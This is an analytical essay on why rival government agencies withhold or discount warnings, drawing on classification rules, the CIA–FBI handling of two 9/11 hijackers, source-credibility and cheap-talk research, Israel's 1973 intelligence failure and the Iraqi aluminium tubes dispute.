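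One remedy is to require warnings to be recorded, so that neither side can deny them. Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, cautions that demands for openness can backfire when officials are trying to protect themselves. Hood and Rothstein looked at six British systems for regulating risks, three of which had faced substantial pressure to be more open. The organisations responded in different ways, but the pattern partly fitted an effort to prevent blame in stages. A public register of warnings might well lead customs to write more carefully and the port to answer on time, but it might also lead the port manager to ring customs first and ask whether a letter is necessary.

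## Classification and the need-to-know rule

Suppose customs learned about the batteries from a secret informant, a clerk at the shipping company. A full letter to the port might expose him, so customs has a reason to say little, apart from any concern about credit or blame. Governments have elaborate rules for protecting such secrets, and these rules can delay a warning even when the agencies aren't rivals.

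### Levels, clearances and compartments

American officials classify information at one of three levels, according to how much harm they expect its disclosure to do to national security. The levels are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A person receives a clearance when the government decides, after a background check, that it can trust them with information up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see particular information only if they need it for an official task, and whoever holds the information usually decides whether they do.

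Some information also belongs to a compartment, which means that only a restricted group may see it and that staff have to read and store it in a specially secured room. An agency that receives information subject to originator control needs permission from the agency that produced it before passing it to anyone else, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), by the Justice Department's inspector general.

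Several of these restrictions can apply to one document. The cover of the CIA inspector general's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) is marked Top Secret, with codes for two compartments, one for human sources and one for intercepted communications. Two more markings impose originator control and bar foreign readers. An official with a Top Secret clearance would still have needed admission to both compartments and a task that required the report, and could not have forwarded it to another agency without the CIA's consent.

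The need-to-know rule depends on the holder of information being able to tell who needs it. This is fairly easy with a missile design but much harder with a sign of a possible threat. A traveller's name may mean little to the analyst who holds it but a great deal to an investigator in another city, who cannot ask for it because he has never heard it.

### What secrecy does to a warning

If nobody at the port has a clearance, customs might withhold a warning from the only people who can move the containers, even if it would like them to have it. Something similar happened at the FBI before September 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's main case database could not hold anything classified above Secret, and that the field offices most involved in the search for two of the hijackers lacked adequate facilities for handling intelligence. A CIA officer in the New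 York office printed out reports that might interest the agents and left them in the secure room. He thought it was up to the agents to come and look, while they thought he was alerting them to everything relevant.

Customs might instead write "move these eleven containers today" and leave out the reason. The duty manager then could not tell whether the request rested on a well-placed informant's report or a hunch. The CIA's reports officers routinely removed details of sources and methods before a report left the agency, and sometimes removed facts that mattered to the receiver as well. The presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (2005) described a similar gap before the Iraq war, when early doubts about "Curveball", an informant whose claims about Iraqi weapons proved false, did not circulate widely among the analysts.

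Customs might also want to make the seizure itself, and so tell the port that the law forbids discussing the shipment. The port could not easily challenge this, because it could not judge whether the information needed protecting without seeing it. The weapons commission found that agencies typically withheld information under rules that were neither clearly defined nor consistently applied. Until the recent push for sharing, it wrote, "No one was held accountable for failure to share information", although people were held accountable for security failures.

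### Secrets as something to trade

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who had chaired a government commission on secrecy, argued in his book *Secrecy* (1998) that secrecy is a form of regulation. It restricts what citizens may know rather than what they may do, and they cannot see it being applied. Within government, he argued, agencies treat secrets as assets and share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets.

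One of Moynihan's main examples was Venona, the US Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence telegrams, which helped to identify Soviet spies in America. A 1949 FBI memo recorded that General Omar Bradley would take responsibility for deciding whether President Truman needed to hear about any of it. Moynihan inferred from thin records that Truman never learned of the project, though Truman may have received some of the substance through other channels.

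Sales's comparison with trade secrets explains why an agency would want to keep information from competitors, and Moynihan argues that classification gives it the legal power to do so. If customs held an unclassified shipping manifest, the port could probably get a copy from the shipping company. But if customs has classified what it knows about the cargo, the port has to go to customs, which can ask for something in return.

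Moynihan's argument is hard to test because an agency may refuse to hand over a file either to get a better trade or to protect an informant's life, and the refusal looks the same. His argument also applies better to intelligence that stays useful than to a warning, which may be worthless by the time the agencies agree on a trade.

### Mihdhar and Hazmi

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that some of an "operational cadre" intended to go to Malaysia's capital, Kuala Lumpur, at the start of January. It reported three first names, Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, to both the CIA and the FBI. The NSA could have identified Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi from its own database, but nobody asked it to check.

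The CIA worked out that Khalid was Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his Saudi passport, which contained a valid visa for repeated visits to the United States. Over the next 20 months it learned a good deal about him and Hazmi but passed on much less than it knew. On 11 September 2001 the two men helped to hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

| Date | What the CIA had learned | What it told the FBI | What it told the State Department, which kept a terrorist watchlist |
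|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Mihdhar had a US visa and was meeting other suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. | He was at the meetings. There is no reliable evidence that it mentioned the visa. | It did not ask for him to be listed. |
| March 2000 | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. | Nothing about the flight | It did not ask for either man to be listed. |
| January 2001 | An informant had picked out "Khallad", a suspected bomber, in a photograph from Malaysia. | Nothing about the identification | No request |
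| May–June 2001 | No major new fact, but one officer was looking at the meetings again. | Three photographs, with Mihdhar's name and route | No request |
| Late August 2001 | Mihdhar had entered the United States again on 4 July. | Both men's travel, on 22 August | It asked for both to be listed, and the department did so on 24 August. |

The FBI nearly learned about the visa at the start. Several of its staff were on loan to the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden. On 5 January 2000 one of them, whom the Justice Department's inspector general calls Dwight, read the cables about the visa and began drafting a CIR, the CIA's standard report to a particular agency, for the FBI's headquarters and New York office. His draft gave Mihdhar's stated destination as New York. At about four that afternoon a CIA desk officer, "Michelle", added a note to the draft: "pls hold off on CIR for now per" the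 unit's deputy chief.

About three hours later, Michelle cabled several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". Investigators found nobody who remembered passing them on and no FBI record of their arrival. In mid-January Dwight e-mailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go" or he should rework it. The CIA could not find a reply. Dwight was not allowed to pass on the information without permission, even by telephone.

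A CIA officer posted to the FBI's operations centre told two supervisors there about Mihdhar's trip. He then wrote down exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained that it had not heard everything. His record did not mention Mihdhar's visa, although he had read several cables about it. What he told the supervisors reached the FBI director's daily briefing, but nobody put it in a database that other agents could search.

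The CIA lost track of the men in Bangkok. When its officers there reported in March that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles, another CIA office replied only that it had read the cable "with interest". The CIA's inspector general found that between January and March, 50 to 60 people, including staff on loan from the FBI and the NSA, had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office in December 1999 to put suspected terrorists forward for the watchlist, but nobody put these two forward for almost 20 months.

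Mihdhar had been on the same flight as Hazmi, though the CIA did not know it. They settled in San Diego, used their own names and rented rooms from an FBI informant. Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000.

That October, al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. The FBI's New York office led the investigation and was looking for Khallad, the man it believed had planned the attack. In January 2001 an informant whom the CIA and FBI shared identified Khallad in one of the Malaysian photographs. The man was actually Hazmi, but the identification would have given the FBI a strong reason to find out who else had been there. A CIA officer reported it in an internal cable, but the edited report that went to other agencies left it out. The FBI agents assumed that these reports were complete and did not ask for more.

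### The wall

By the summer of 2001 there was a second barrier, inside the FBI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the government wiretap suspected foreign agents under looser standards than in criminal cases. Sales explains that officials originally had to certify that gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the wiretap, which courts and officials came to read as the primary purpose. To prevent prosecutors from using the looser law to get around the stricter one, the Justice Department issued procedures in 1995 that regulated contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors. People called this separation "the wall".

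The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the 1995 procedures almost immediately. FBI agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share intelligence wiretaps with colleagues working on criminal cases, and then that they could not share any intelligence with them at all.

Some of the real rules also became stricter. After errors were found in many wiretap applications, the special court that approves them began to require its permission before criminal investigators could see the results. The CIA and NSA had to label any intelligence from these wiretaps that they gave the FBI. The NSA said that sorting its reports would delay them, so it labeled all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. Criminal investigators then needed the NSA's approval to see any of these reports, which the NSA said usually took one to five business days.

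On 11 June 2001 an FBI headquarters analyst, "Donna", took three of the Malaysian photographs to New York and asked the agents on the Cole case whether they recognised a suspect. The agents wanted to know more about the pictures, but one of them, "Scott", told the Justice Department's inspector general that she refused to say more because of the wall. Donna said she had passed on everything the CIA had told her about the photographs. But because of the label, she withheld NSA reports linking Mihdhar to the suspected terrorist facility, although the NSA had sent the same information to the New York office 18 months earlier.

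Donna also believed she could not leave the photographs in New York without the CIA's permission, but the CIA officer who had given them to her later said that she could have shared them anywhere within the FBI. In August, she and a colleague were still discussing clearance to show them to a prisoner in Yemen, unaware that Yemeni officials had had them since January. Scott later agreed that an agent working on intelligence cases could have heard the NSA information while he and the other criminal investigators left the room, but nobody had suggested this.

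The wall became an issue again after the FBI learned that Mihdhar was in the country. On 27 August Donna asked the NSA to let the Cole agents see its information, and the NSA says it agreed within a day. But on the 28th she asked Scott to delete a draft containing the information, and early on the 29th she wrote that criminal investigators were still not cleared to read it. She also reported legal advice that no criminal agent could attend an interview with Mihdhar. Scott replied that "someday someone will die". The FBI assigned the search to one agent, who had never run an intelligence investigation and who started work on 4 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules, and that Scott could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole case.

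The wall therefore helps to explain what went wrong in June and August 2001, but not why the CIA did not tell the FBI about a visa in January 2000. The wall separated investigators within the Justice Department and did not prevent the CIA from sharing that information. The quarrel between Donna and Scott also shows that even colleagues in the same agency can fail to share information.

### Why the message stayed a draft

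The official inquiries agree on most of the events but not on the reasons. The Justice Department's inspector general could not determine why the CIA never sent Dwight's message. Everyone involved said they remembered nothing about it. The CIA's inspector general thought the message was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing, and blamed the failure to watchlist the men on excessive workload, unclear duties and mismanagement. Editing could plausibly explain a hold that was only "for now", and an overworked unit may have forgotten to send the message. But the editing explanation doesn't fit very well with Dwight's e-mail, in which he offered to rewrite the message.

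Congress's joint inquiry had put more of the blame on the agencies' separate missions, legal powers and cultures. It argued that the CIA's efforts to protect its sources had made it reluctant to share information. The 9/11 Commission criticised that culture too, but saw the case mainly as a failure of management. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe treatment, without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

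Sales suspects self-interest, chiefly the fear of losing control of the case to the FBI. Mark Rossini, one of the FBI agents on loan to the CIA unit, gave this some support in the 2009 television documentary *The Spy Factory*. He said he had wanted to tell the FBI about the visa, but a CIA officer told him the case was not in its jurisdiction. If he was right, the motive was to keep control of the case rather than to protect secrets. But his account came nine years after the event, and the FBI staff on loan had all told the inspector general that they did not recall learning of the visa at the time. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, speculated in an interview released in 2011 that the CIA had hidden the men because it hoped to recruit them. Former CIA director George Tenet and two former colleagues publicly rejected this, and Clarke had no direct evidence for it.

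Relations were bad. An FBI supervisor on loan to the unit said he had "walked into a buzz saw" when he arrived. Some CIA staff called another FBI agent there a "mole" for the New York office, and one said the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the FBI. But the unit sent out more than 1,000 CIRs between July 1999 and September 2001, most of them to the FBI, so hostility alone does not explain why it held back this one.

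Secrecy also made the question harder to answer. The Justice Department's inspector general had no direct access to the CIA's databases and at first could read its documents but not copy them. His staff found Dwight's draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of files that FBI employees had opened.

It is also uncertain whether the message would have prevented the attacks. The CIA's inspector general thought that earlier watchlisting could have kept Mihdhar out of the United States in July 2001, and that surveillance of the two men might have led to other plotters. The head of the FBI's San Diego office, quoted by CBS News, said that the Justice Department's review greatly exaggerated what local agents could have done. That review found that the FBI had no effective programme for analysing intelligence, so the bureau might have filed the message without acting on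 it.

### The case for keeping secrets

If the port's staff gossip about the clerk at the shipping company, he may lose his job or his life, and customs will get no more warnings from him. The weapons commission warned that even accidental disclosures can lead to "dead agents" or ruin technical systems that cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade to acquire. A warning that reveals its source may therefore prevent one disaster but make later ones harder to detect.

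Wide access carries a different risk, that of leaks. After 2001 the government opened more of its databases to more people. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables that the State Department had made available over a shared military network. WikiLeaks published them, and the department disconnected its cable database from the network. In 2023 investigators traced another large leak to Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems. He had a Top Secret clearance but no need to know most of what he posted online.

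These leaks are a good reason to enforce the need-to-know rule on large databases, but a weaker reason to withhold a warning from someone who can use it. Telling a few FBI investigators about one man's visa would have exposed far less than opening the CIA's files to thousands of readers.

The weapons commission wanted officials to treat the decision whether to share information as risk management, weighing the danger of exposing a source against the danger of leaving someone uninformed. It accepted that limiting access would often be right, but objected to letting the agency that collected the information decide, because that agency tends to undervalue sharing. It proposed a single office, under the director of national intelligence, that would be responsible for both sharing and security. It also denied that an agency owns what it collects, and said officials hold information "in trust for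 the nation". Ending agencies' claims to their information is the one remedy that Sales rejects outright.

Twenty years later, restrictive markings were still often the default. For *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, Byman (2025) interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and other experts. He found that American officials often barred foreign readers even when the information did not involve highly sensitive sources or methods. Individual officers faced harsh penalties for sharing information by mistake, so they had reason to add the marking when in doubt. The study covers allied governments, not rival agencies in Washington, and Byman asked mainly about problems. But the incentive he describes would affect any officer who has to choose a marking. In 2001, by contrast, the NSA used a blanket label because sorting the reports would have taken too long.

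### Telling a cause from an excuse

A secrecy rule is the cause of a failure to warn if the official would have sent the warning without the rule, and an excuse if he would have found another reason to keep quiet. His own account will rarely show which it was, but his other decisions may.

An official who wants to warn someone but thinks a rule forbids it will usually ask for permission or look for a version he can send. Donna asked the NSA and got an answer within a day. But she asked 11 weeks after the New York meeting, and there is no sign that anyone had asked earlier. The label can explain a delay of a few days, but inattention or a mistaken view of the rules better explains the delay over the rest of the summer.

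Secrecy is a poor explanation for the CIA's failure to put Mihdhar on a U.S. watchlist. In January 2000, while the CIA was trying to trace him in Thailand, his name went on a watchlist at the airport there. If his name could go to Thai officials, it was hardly too secret for the State Department. This does not prove rivalry, since the CIA was looking for him in Thailand and may not have thought about what would happen if he left.

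An agency's refusal to share intelligence is more suspicious if it ends when the agency's bargaining position changes. The NSA stopped refusing to share bin Laden's telephone calls when its bargaining position changed, although the calls were no less sensitive than before. The case is still ambiguous because the investigators' planned antennas could have exposed the operation.

Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for what happened to Dwight's message. The CIA regularly sent classified reports to the FBI through the same channel, and the note on the draft did not mention a source that needed protection. If customs were worried about its clerk, it could leave him out of the letter, brief one trusted officer at the port in person, or arrange a seemingly routine fire inspection that started with the eleven containers. If it refused to do any of these things, the port would have good reason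 to doubt that the secrecy was meant to protect the clerk.

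## Source credibility, fair discounting and bias against a rival

If customs leaves its clerk out of the letter, the port manager receives a conclusion without the evidence for it, and how much he believes it will depend on what he thinks of customs. He may suspect that customs officers know little about batteries, or that they know plenty but are exaggerating to win the inspection yard. Either doubt would lead him to give the letter less weight, and either could be reasonable.

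### Competence and honesty

Source credibility is the receiver's judgment of a source's competence to tell when a danger is real and its honesty in reporting what it finds. An agency can be honest about most subjects but slant its reports on one. Customs, for example, might be entirely reliable about smuggled cigarettes but less so about anything that affects the yard.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran something close to the same-message test on history students at Yale. Each student read four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. For each article, only the source named at the end varied between students. The submarine article named either Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda.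 In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda so.

The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The researchers measured net opinion change, which was the share of cases in which students moved towards an article's conclusion minus the share in which they moved away from it. This was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% when the article was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to Pravda. Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

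Four weeks later the gap had closed, to about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, probably because the students no longer connected the arguments with their sources. A similar change at customs would probably come too late to help much, since the batteries may catch fire this week.

The experiment shows that a name alone can change what people believe, but it doesn't show that the change was unfair. The students rated only trustworthiness, yet Oppenheimer also knew far more about atomic energy than Pravda's journalists did, so the result doesn't separate the effect of honesty from that of competence. Nobody read an unsigned article, so the distrusted names may have reduced belief, or the trusted ones may have increased it.

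### How much discounting is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how far a warning should move someone. The receiver needs three numbers: the chance of the danger before the warning (p), how often the source warns when the danger is real (h), and how often it warns when there is no danger (f). The chance after a warning is then

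p × h ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 5% of suspicious shipments are dangerous, and customs issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspicious shipments, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless, so customs issues 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. A warning therefore raises the chance that a shipment is dangerous from 5% to 45 in 140, or about 32%.

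If the manager thinks customs warns about half of the harmless shipments, he expects 475 false alarms alongside the 45 true ones, so the same letter raises the chance only to about 9%.

| Chance before the warning | Source warns when danger is real | Source warns when there is none | Chance after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
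| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |

The third row describes an agency that warns about nearly everything to avoid blame, so its letters carry no information, even when they are sincere.

The calculation is the same whether the false alarms come from incompetence or dishonesty, but the remedy is different. Customs could fix incompetence by hiring a chemist, while the port will keep suspecting dishonesty as long as both agencies want the yard.

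The last row can mislead anyone investigating a disaster. A manager who trusts customs but thought a fire very unlikely to begin with puts the chance of one at 8% after the warning. A manager who distrusts customs but started at 5% puts it at 9%. Both appear to have dismissed the warning, but only the second gave it less weight because of who sent it.

A warning can justify action even after a heavy discount. A 9% chance is close to the probability Grabo thought sufficient for action at Pearl Harbor. Because the containers are beside a fuel store, that chance may well be reason enough to move them, or at least to send someone to check them.

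### Why an interested sender conveys less

So far we have assumed that customs has a fixed false-alarm rate. But an agency chooses what to write, and it knows that the reader will allow for its motives. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if the sender can send them without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

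In their best-known example, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the danger. The sender wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, b, called the bias. Each is worse off the further the precaution is from the level they want. At the port, customs might want more precaution than the manager does because it doesn't have to deal with the delayed ships.

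Suppose b is 0.1. If the port believed whatever number customs reported, customs would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.4. The port would learn to subtract 0.1, customs would then add more, and soon the port could learn nothing from exact numbers.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose customs can only write "minor" for a danger below 0.3 or "serious" for one above it, and the port responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". If the danger is exactly 0.3, customs would like a precaution of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the words. If the danger is 0.25, it would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully writes "minor". Customs has no reason to lie, but the port learns very little. From a "serious" letter, it learns only that the danger is between 0.3 and 1.

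Customs must be indifferent between the two messages at the dividing line, which puts the line at ½ − 2b. As the bias b grows, the line moves down, and it reaches zero when the bias is one quarter. No "minor" range is left at that point, so customs would write "serious" whatever it knew, and the port would learn nothing from the letter.

Smaller biases allow more messages. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that in this example each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so the scale gets coarser towards the dangerous end.

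| Bias (b) | Most messages that can carry meaning | Where the ranges divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere, so the message is empty |

The table implies that when an agency tends to exaggerate, the receiver of its warnings can tell trivial dangers from small ones fairly well but cannot tell large dangers from catastrophic ones, where the distinction matters most.

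The port's scepticism in this model involves no hostility, and it also hurts customs. On average across all possible dangers, both agencies would do better if customs could commit to reporting honestly, but a promise to do so would itself be cheap talk.

The limit of one quarter applies only to this set-up. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that if some messages go astray at random, communication becomes possible for biases up to one half. A port that receives a "minor" message can't be sure that it isn't an error, so it takes slightly more precaution than it otherwise would. This is closer to what customs wanted, so customs becomes more willing to send such messages. People also seem to be more honest than the theory assumes. In the laboratory tests reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less information as their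 interests moved away from the receivers', as expected, but still more than the theory predicts.

The result also depends on the receiver being unable to check the claim. Customs could not easily produce a photograph of the batteries if the containers held scrap iron, so a photograph is not cheap talk. When secrecy rules remove the evidence from a warning and leave only the conclusion, the warning becomes cheap talk. An agency with a known interest in the outcome then loses more credibility than a neutral one would.

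*Advice and Competence* (2025) models expert bureaucracies as advisers to a political leader, who faces a trade-off between receiving advice more often and receiving more informative advice. In this model, the leader sometimes does best with an adviser of limited competence.

### Where bias begins

Bias against a rival is the discount that remains when both sources are equally competent and honest and have equally good evidence. This definition is stricter than the same-message test. A manager whose own inspector is right more often can fail that test without being biased, because he has good reason to give the same message more weight when it comes from that inspector.

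In the example with 1,000 shipments, suppose the port's own records show that customs warns about 10% of harmless shipments, but the manager acts as if it warns about 50%. After reading the letter, he should have put the risk at 32%, but he put it at only 9%. If he had seen the records, the 23-point gap is bias. If nobody keeps such records, he has to guess how often customs gives false warnings, and the contest for the yard is a legitimate reason to guess high.

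Rivalry therefore makes a warning less likely to be believed in two ways that are hard to separate. It gives the sender a motive to exaggerate, which the receiver should allow for. It may also make the receiver reluctant to admit that a competitor is right, and discounting a warning for that reason is unjustified. Experimenters can separate the two effects because they can keep the message the same and choose who sends it.

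### Advice from strangers

People discount advice even when no rival is involved. In a series of studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants noticed whether the advice was good or poor, but discounted both kinds.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, later measured this by asking 30 Israeli students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them each question again, with their own first answer and one from another student, identified only by a letter. They could revise their answers and earned a small bonus for each one that was more accurate than average.

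Yaniv measured the weight a student gave to advice as the share of the distance the student moved from their first answer towards the adviser's. His sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened. If a student first says 1905, the adviser says 1830, and the student settles on 1885, the student has moved 20 of a possible 75 years, a weight of 0.27. The average in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.50, the weight that would count both answers equally. The canal opened in 1869, so in this example the midpoint between the two answers would have been much more accurate.

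The advisers came from the same pool of social science students as the people they advised, so on average there was no reason to think them less competent, and they had no motive to mislead. Discounting their advice was therefore bias by the definition above, but it can't have been bias against a rival. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinions but cannot see an adviser's reasons. An agency is in much the same position when it receives a message from outside without the supporting file.

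Other explanations are possible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, suggests that distrust is a sensible default because advisers may be careless or deceitful, and that people bring this habit into the laboratory. *Social information use and social information waste*, a review, concludes that no single explanation covers the whole effect.

The research also found that people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more heavily, that advice got less weight the further it was from someone's first opinion, and that an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. An expert agency that has already published a reassuring estimate is therefore likely to give little weight to an alarming report, even if it doesn't dislike the sender, and particularly if the sender has been wrong before.

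### Ideas from rivals

*Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) tested rivalry directly by comparing reactions to good ideas from a rival inside one's own organisation and from a rival at a competing one. According to an article of the same title from the business school Chicago Booth, the participants were MBA students. They wrote about rivals they had known, rated how threatened they felt, and said how much time and money they would devote to learning about those rivals' ideas.

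The students avoided an internal rival's knowledge more as that rival seemed more threatening, but pursued an external rival's knowledge more as the threat increased. In a second study, they expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's idea, because borrowing from a colleague made them look like followers, while borrowing from a competitor made them look vigilant. As a result, they valued the internal rival's idea less.

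In the last study, some students first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. This made them less resistant to internal rivals' ideas and less eager for outsiders' ideas. They had learned nothing new about either rival's competence or honesty, so the change suggests that the bias came from a threatened ego rather than a fair judgment of the source.

Two agencies in one government resemble internal rivals, because they answer to the same superiors and compete for the same rewards. If the finding carries over, a port manager would resist a letter from customs more than one from a competing port abroad. An intelligence service might study a stolen enemy document more eagerly than a report from another service in its own government.

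The results from business students may not carry over fully to government, because the students were filling in a questionnaire about hypothetical money. Status has real consequences in government, where an official who accepts a rival's warning may help the rival win a budget, so the official faces a larger threat than the students did. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) used two case studies and a survey of managers to show a related pattern at work, that preferring outsiders' knowledge is common.

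On the other hand, several people in an agency may read a warning, some of them with no stake in the quarrel, and intelligence services have procedures for grading sources. The experiments also concerned ideas that might bring an advantage, such as a marketing plan, whereas an agency that ignores a warning risks a loss. And the students reported how much they valued an idea or would use it, which is not quite the same as whether they believed it, since someone may think a rival is right and still not want to be seen following the rival's lead.

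OBHDP, the newsletter of an academic journal on organisational behaviour, describes newer research in which managers were more open to outside ideas when they feared being outcompeted, but less open when the ideas might not work with their existing systems. A port with no procedure for misdeclared cargo may resist the customs letter for that reason alone.

The advice experiments probably apply to agencies better than the rivalry experiments do. People in them discounted advice mainly because they knew their own reasons but not the other person's, and that problem is at least as strong between agencies. But neither set of results shows how large the effect would be among professional analysts, and no experiment has given two real agencies the same warning under different letterheads.

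### Israel, October 1973

On the night of 5 October 1973, Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met an Egyptian informant in London, who told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, around sunset. The message reached Israel before dawn. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, and the Israeli army was badly unprepared.

The informant was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. The Mossad ran him, but military intelligence, known as Aman and led by Major General Eli Zeira, was responsible for judging whether war was likely. Until the last day Aman rated the probability of war as low. Even on the morning of 6 October, after receiving Marwan's message, Zeira told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that he did not think Sadat needed a war.

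Zeira had some good reasons for caution. Marwan had warned of war before, in late 1972 and again in the spring of 1973, when he gave a date in May. That spring Zeira judged an attack unlikely, while the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations. No attack came, and Zeira seemed to have been right. By October, Marwan had given at least two warnings that no attack had followed, and under Bayes' rule such a record should lower confidence in a new warning.

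How much it should count is less clear. Sadat may have planned to attack in the spring and then put it off, which would look like a false alarm to the other side. The circumstances had also changed. In October two armies were massed on Israel's borders, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Suppose these signs alone justified a 20% chance of war, which is an invented but not extravagant figure. Even a poor source, one that warns in 90% of cases when an attack is coming and 50% of cases when it isn't, would then raise the chance to 31%, so fair discounting could not have brought the estimate back down to "low".

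Aman's low estimate rested on a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Someone who firmly believed this would already think war very unlikely, and would doubt any warning of it, whoever sent it.

Aman's treatment of its own staff suggests that this was the larger problem. On 1 and 3 October Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the army's southern command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise on the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack. His superior did not send the papers on to headquarters. Siman-Tov did not work for a rival agency, yet his warning did not get as far as the Mossad's, which reached the prime minister. The comparison is imperfect, because Siman-Tov, a lieutenant, had less standing than an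 informant in Sadat's circle, and Zeira apparently did not see the papers before the war.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed Aman's stubborn attachment to the Concept and in 1974 recommended Zeira's removal. In a book published in 1993, Zeira argued that he had given the country's leaders the facts about the enemy's deployments, and that they were capable of drawing their own conclusions and taking precautions. He also argued that the Mossad's source was a double agent who had lulled Israel with false alarms, then warned it too late and gave the wrong hour for the attack.

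The historian Ahron Bregman also came to believe that Marwan had deceived Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of Israeli intelligence, rejects the idea, and the Mossad has stood by its source. An agent sent to deceive Israel would have served Egypt best by saying nothing on 5 October, but Marwan's warning led Meir to approve a large call-up of reserves several hours before the attack. The wrong hour may have been an innocent mistake, because Sadat and the Syrians settled the time only days before, when Marwan was abroad. Marwan died in 2007 after a fall from his London balcony. Egypt buried him with honours and President Hosni Mubarak called him a patriot, although a government betrayed from within might have said so anyway.

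In judging Zeira, what he believed about Marwan in 1973 matters more than whether Marwan was a double agent. Much of the Concept rested on secret Egyptian documents that Marwan had supplied, including records of Sadat's requests for Soviet weapons. If Aman thought Marwan was honest, it should have taken his warning seriously, and if it thought he was working for Egypt, it should have doubted the documents that made war look unlikely. Bar-Joseph adds that Marwan had reported Sadat's decision to fight without waiting for the weapons, and that Aman did not revise the Concept. Aman seems to have trusted Marwan only when he supported its view.

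That pattern is a bias in favour of Aman's own opinion. From the advice experiments, we would expect it even without any rivalry, because Aman's analysts were experts, the warning was far from their published estimate, and the source had already damaged his own reputation. Perhaps Zeira also resented a service whose chief could take an agent's word straight to the prime minister. Showing that resentment mattered would require evidence that Zeira would have believed Marwan if Aman had been running him, and no such evidence has come to light.

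### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. One of its analysts concluded that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The US Energy Department, whose laboratories had built and run centrifuges, disagreed. Its specialists thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to be a sensible choice for centrifuges, and pointed out that they matched the tubes Iraq already used in artillery rockets.

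The CIA therefore discounted a rival's reason to doubt a warning, rather than a warning itself. The case is still useful because the discounted agency was the more competent of the two on the matter, so the usual defence of discounting, that the other side knows less, did not apply.

The formal intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded their disagreement about the tubes. After the invasion, American investigators found no revived centrifuge programme and concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

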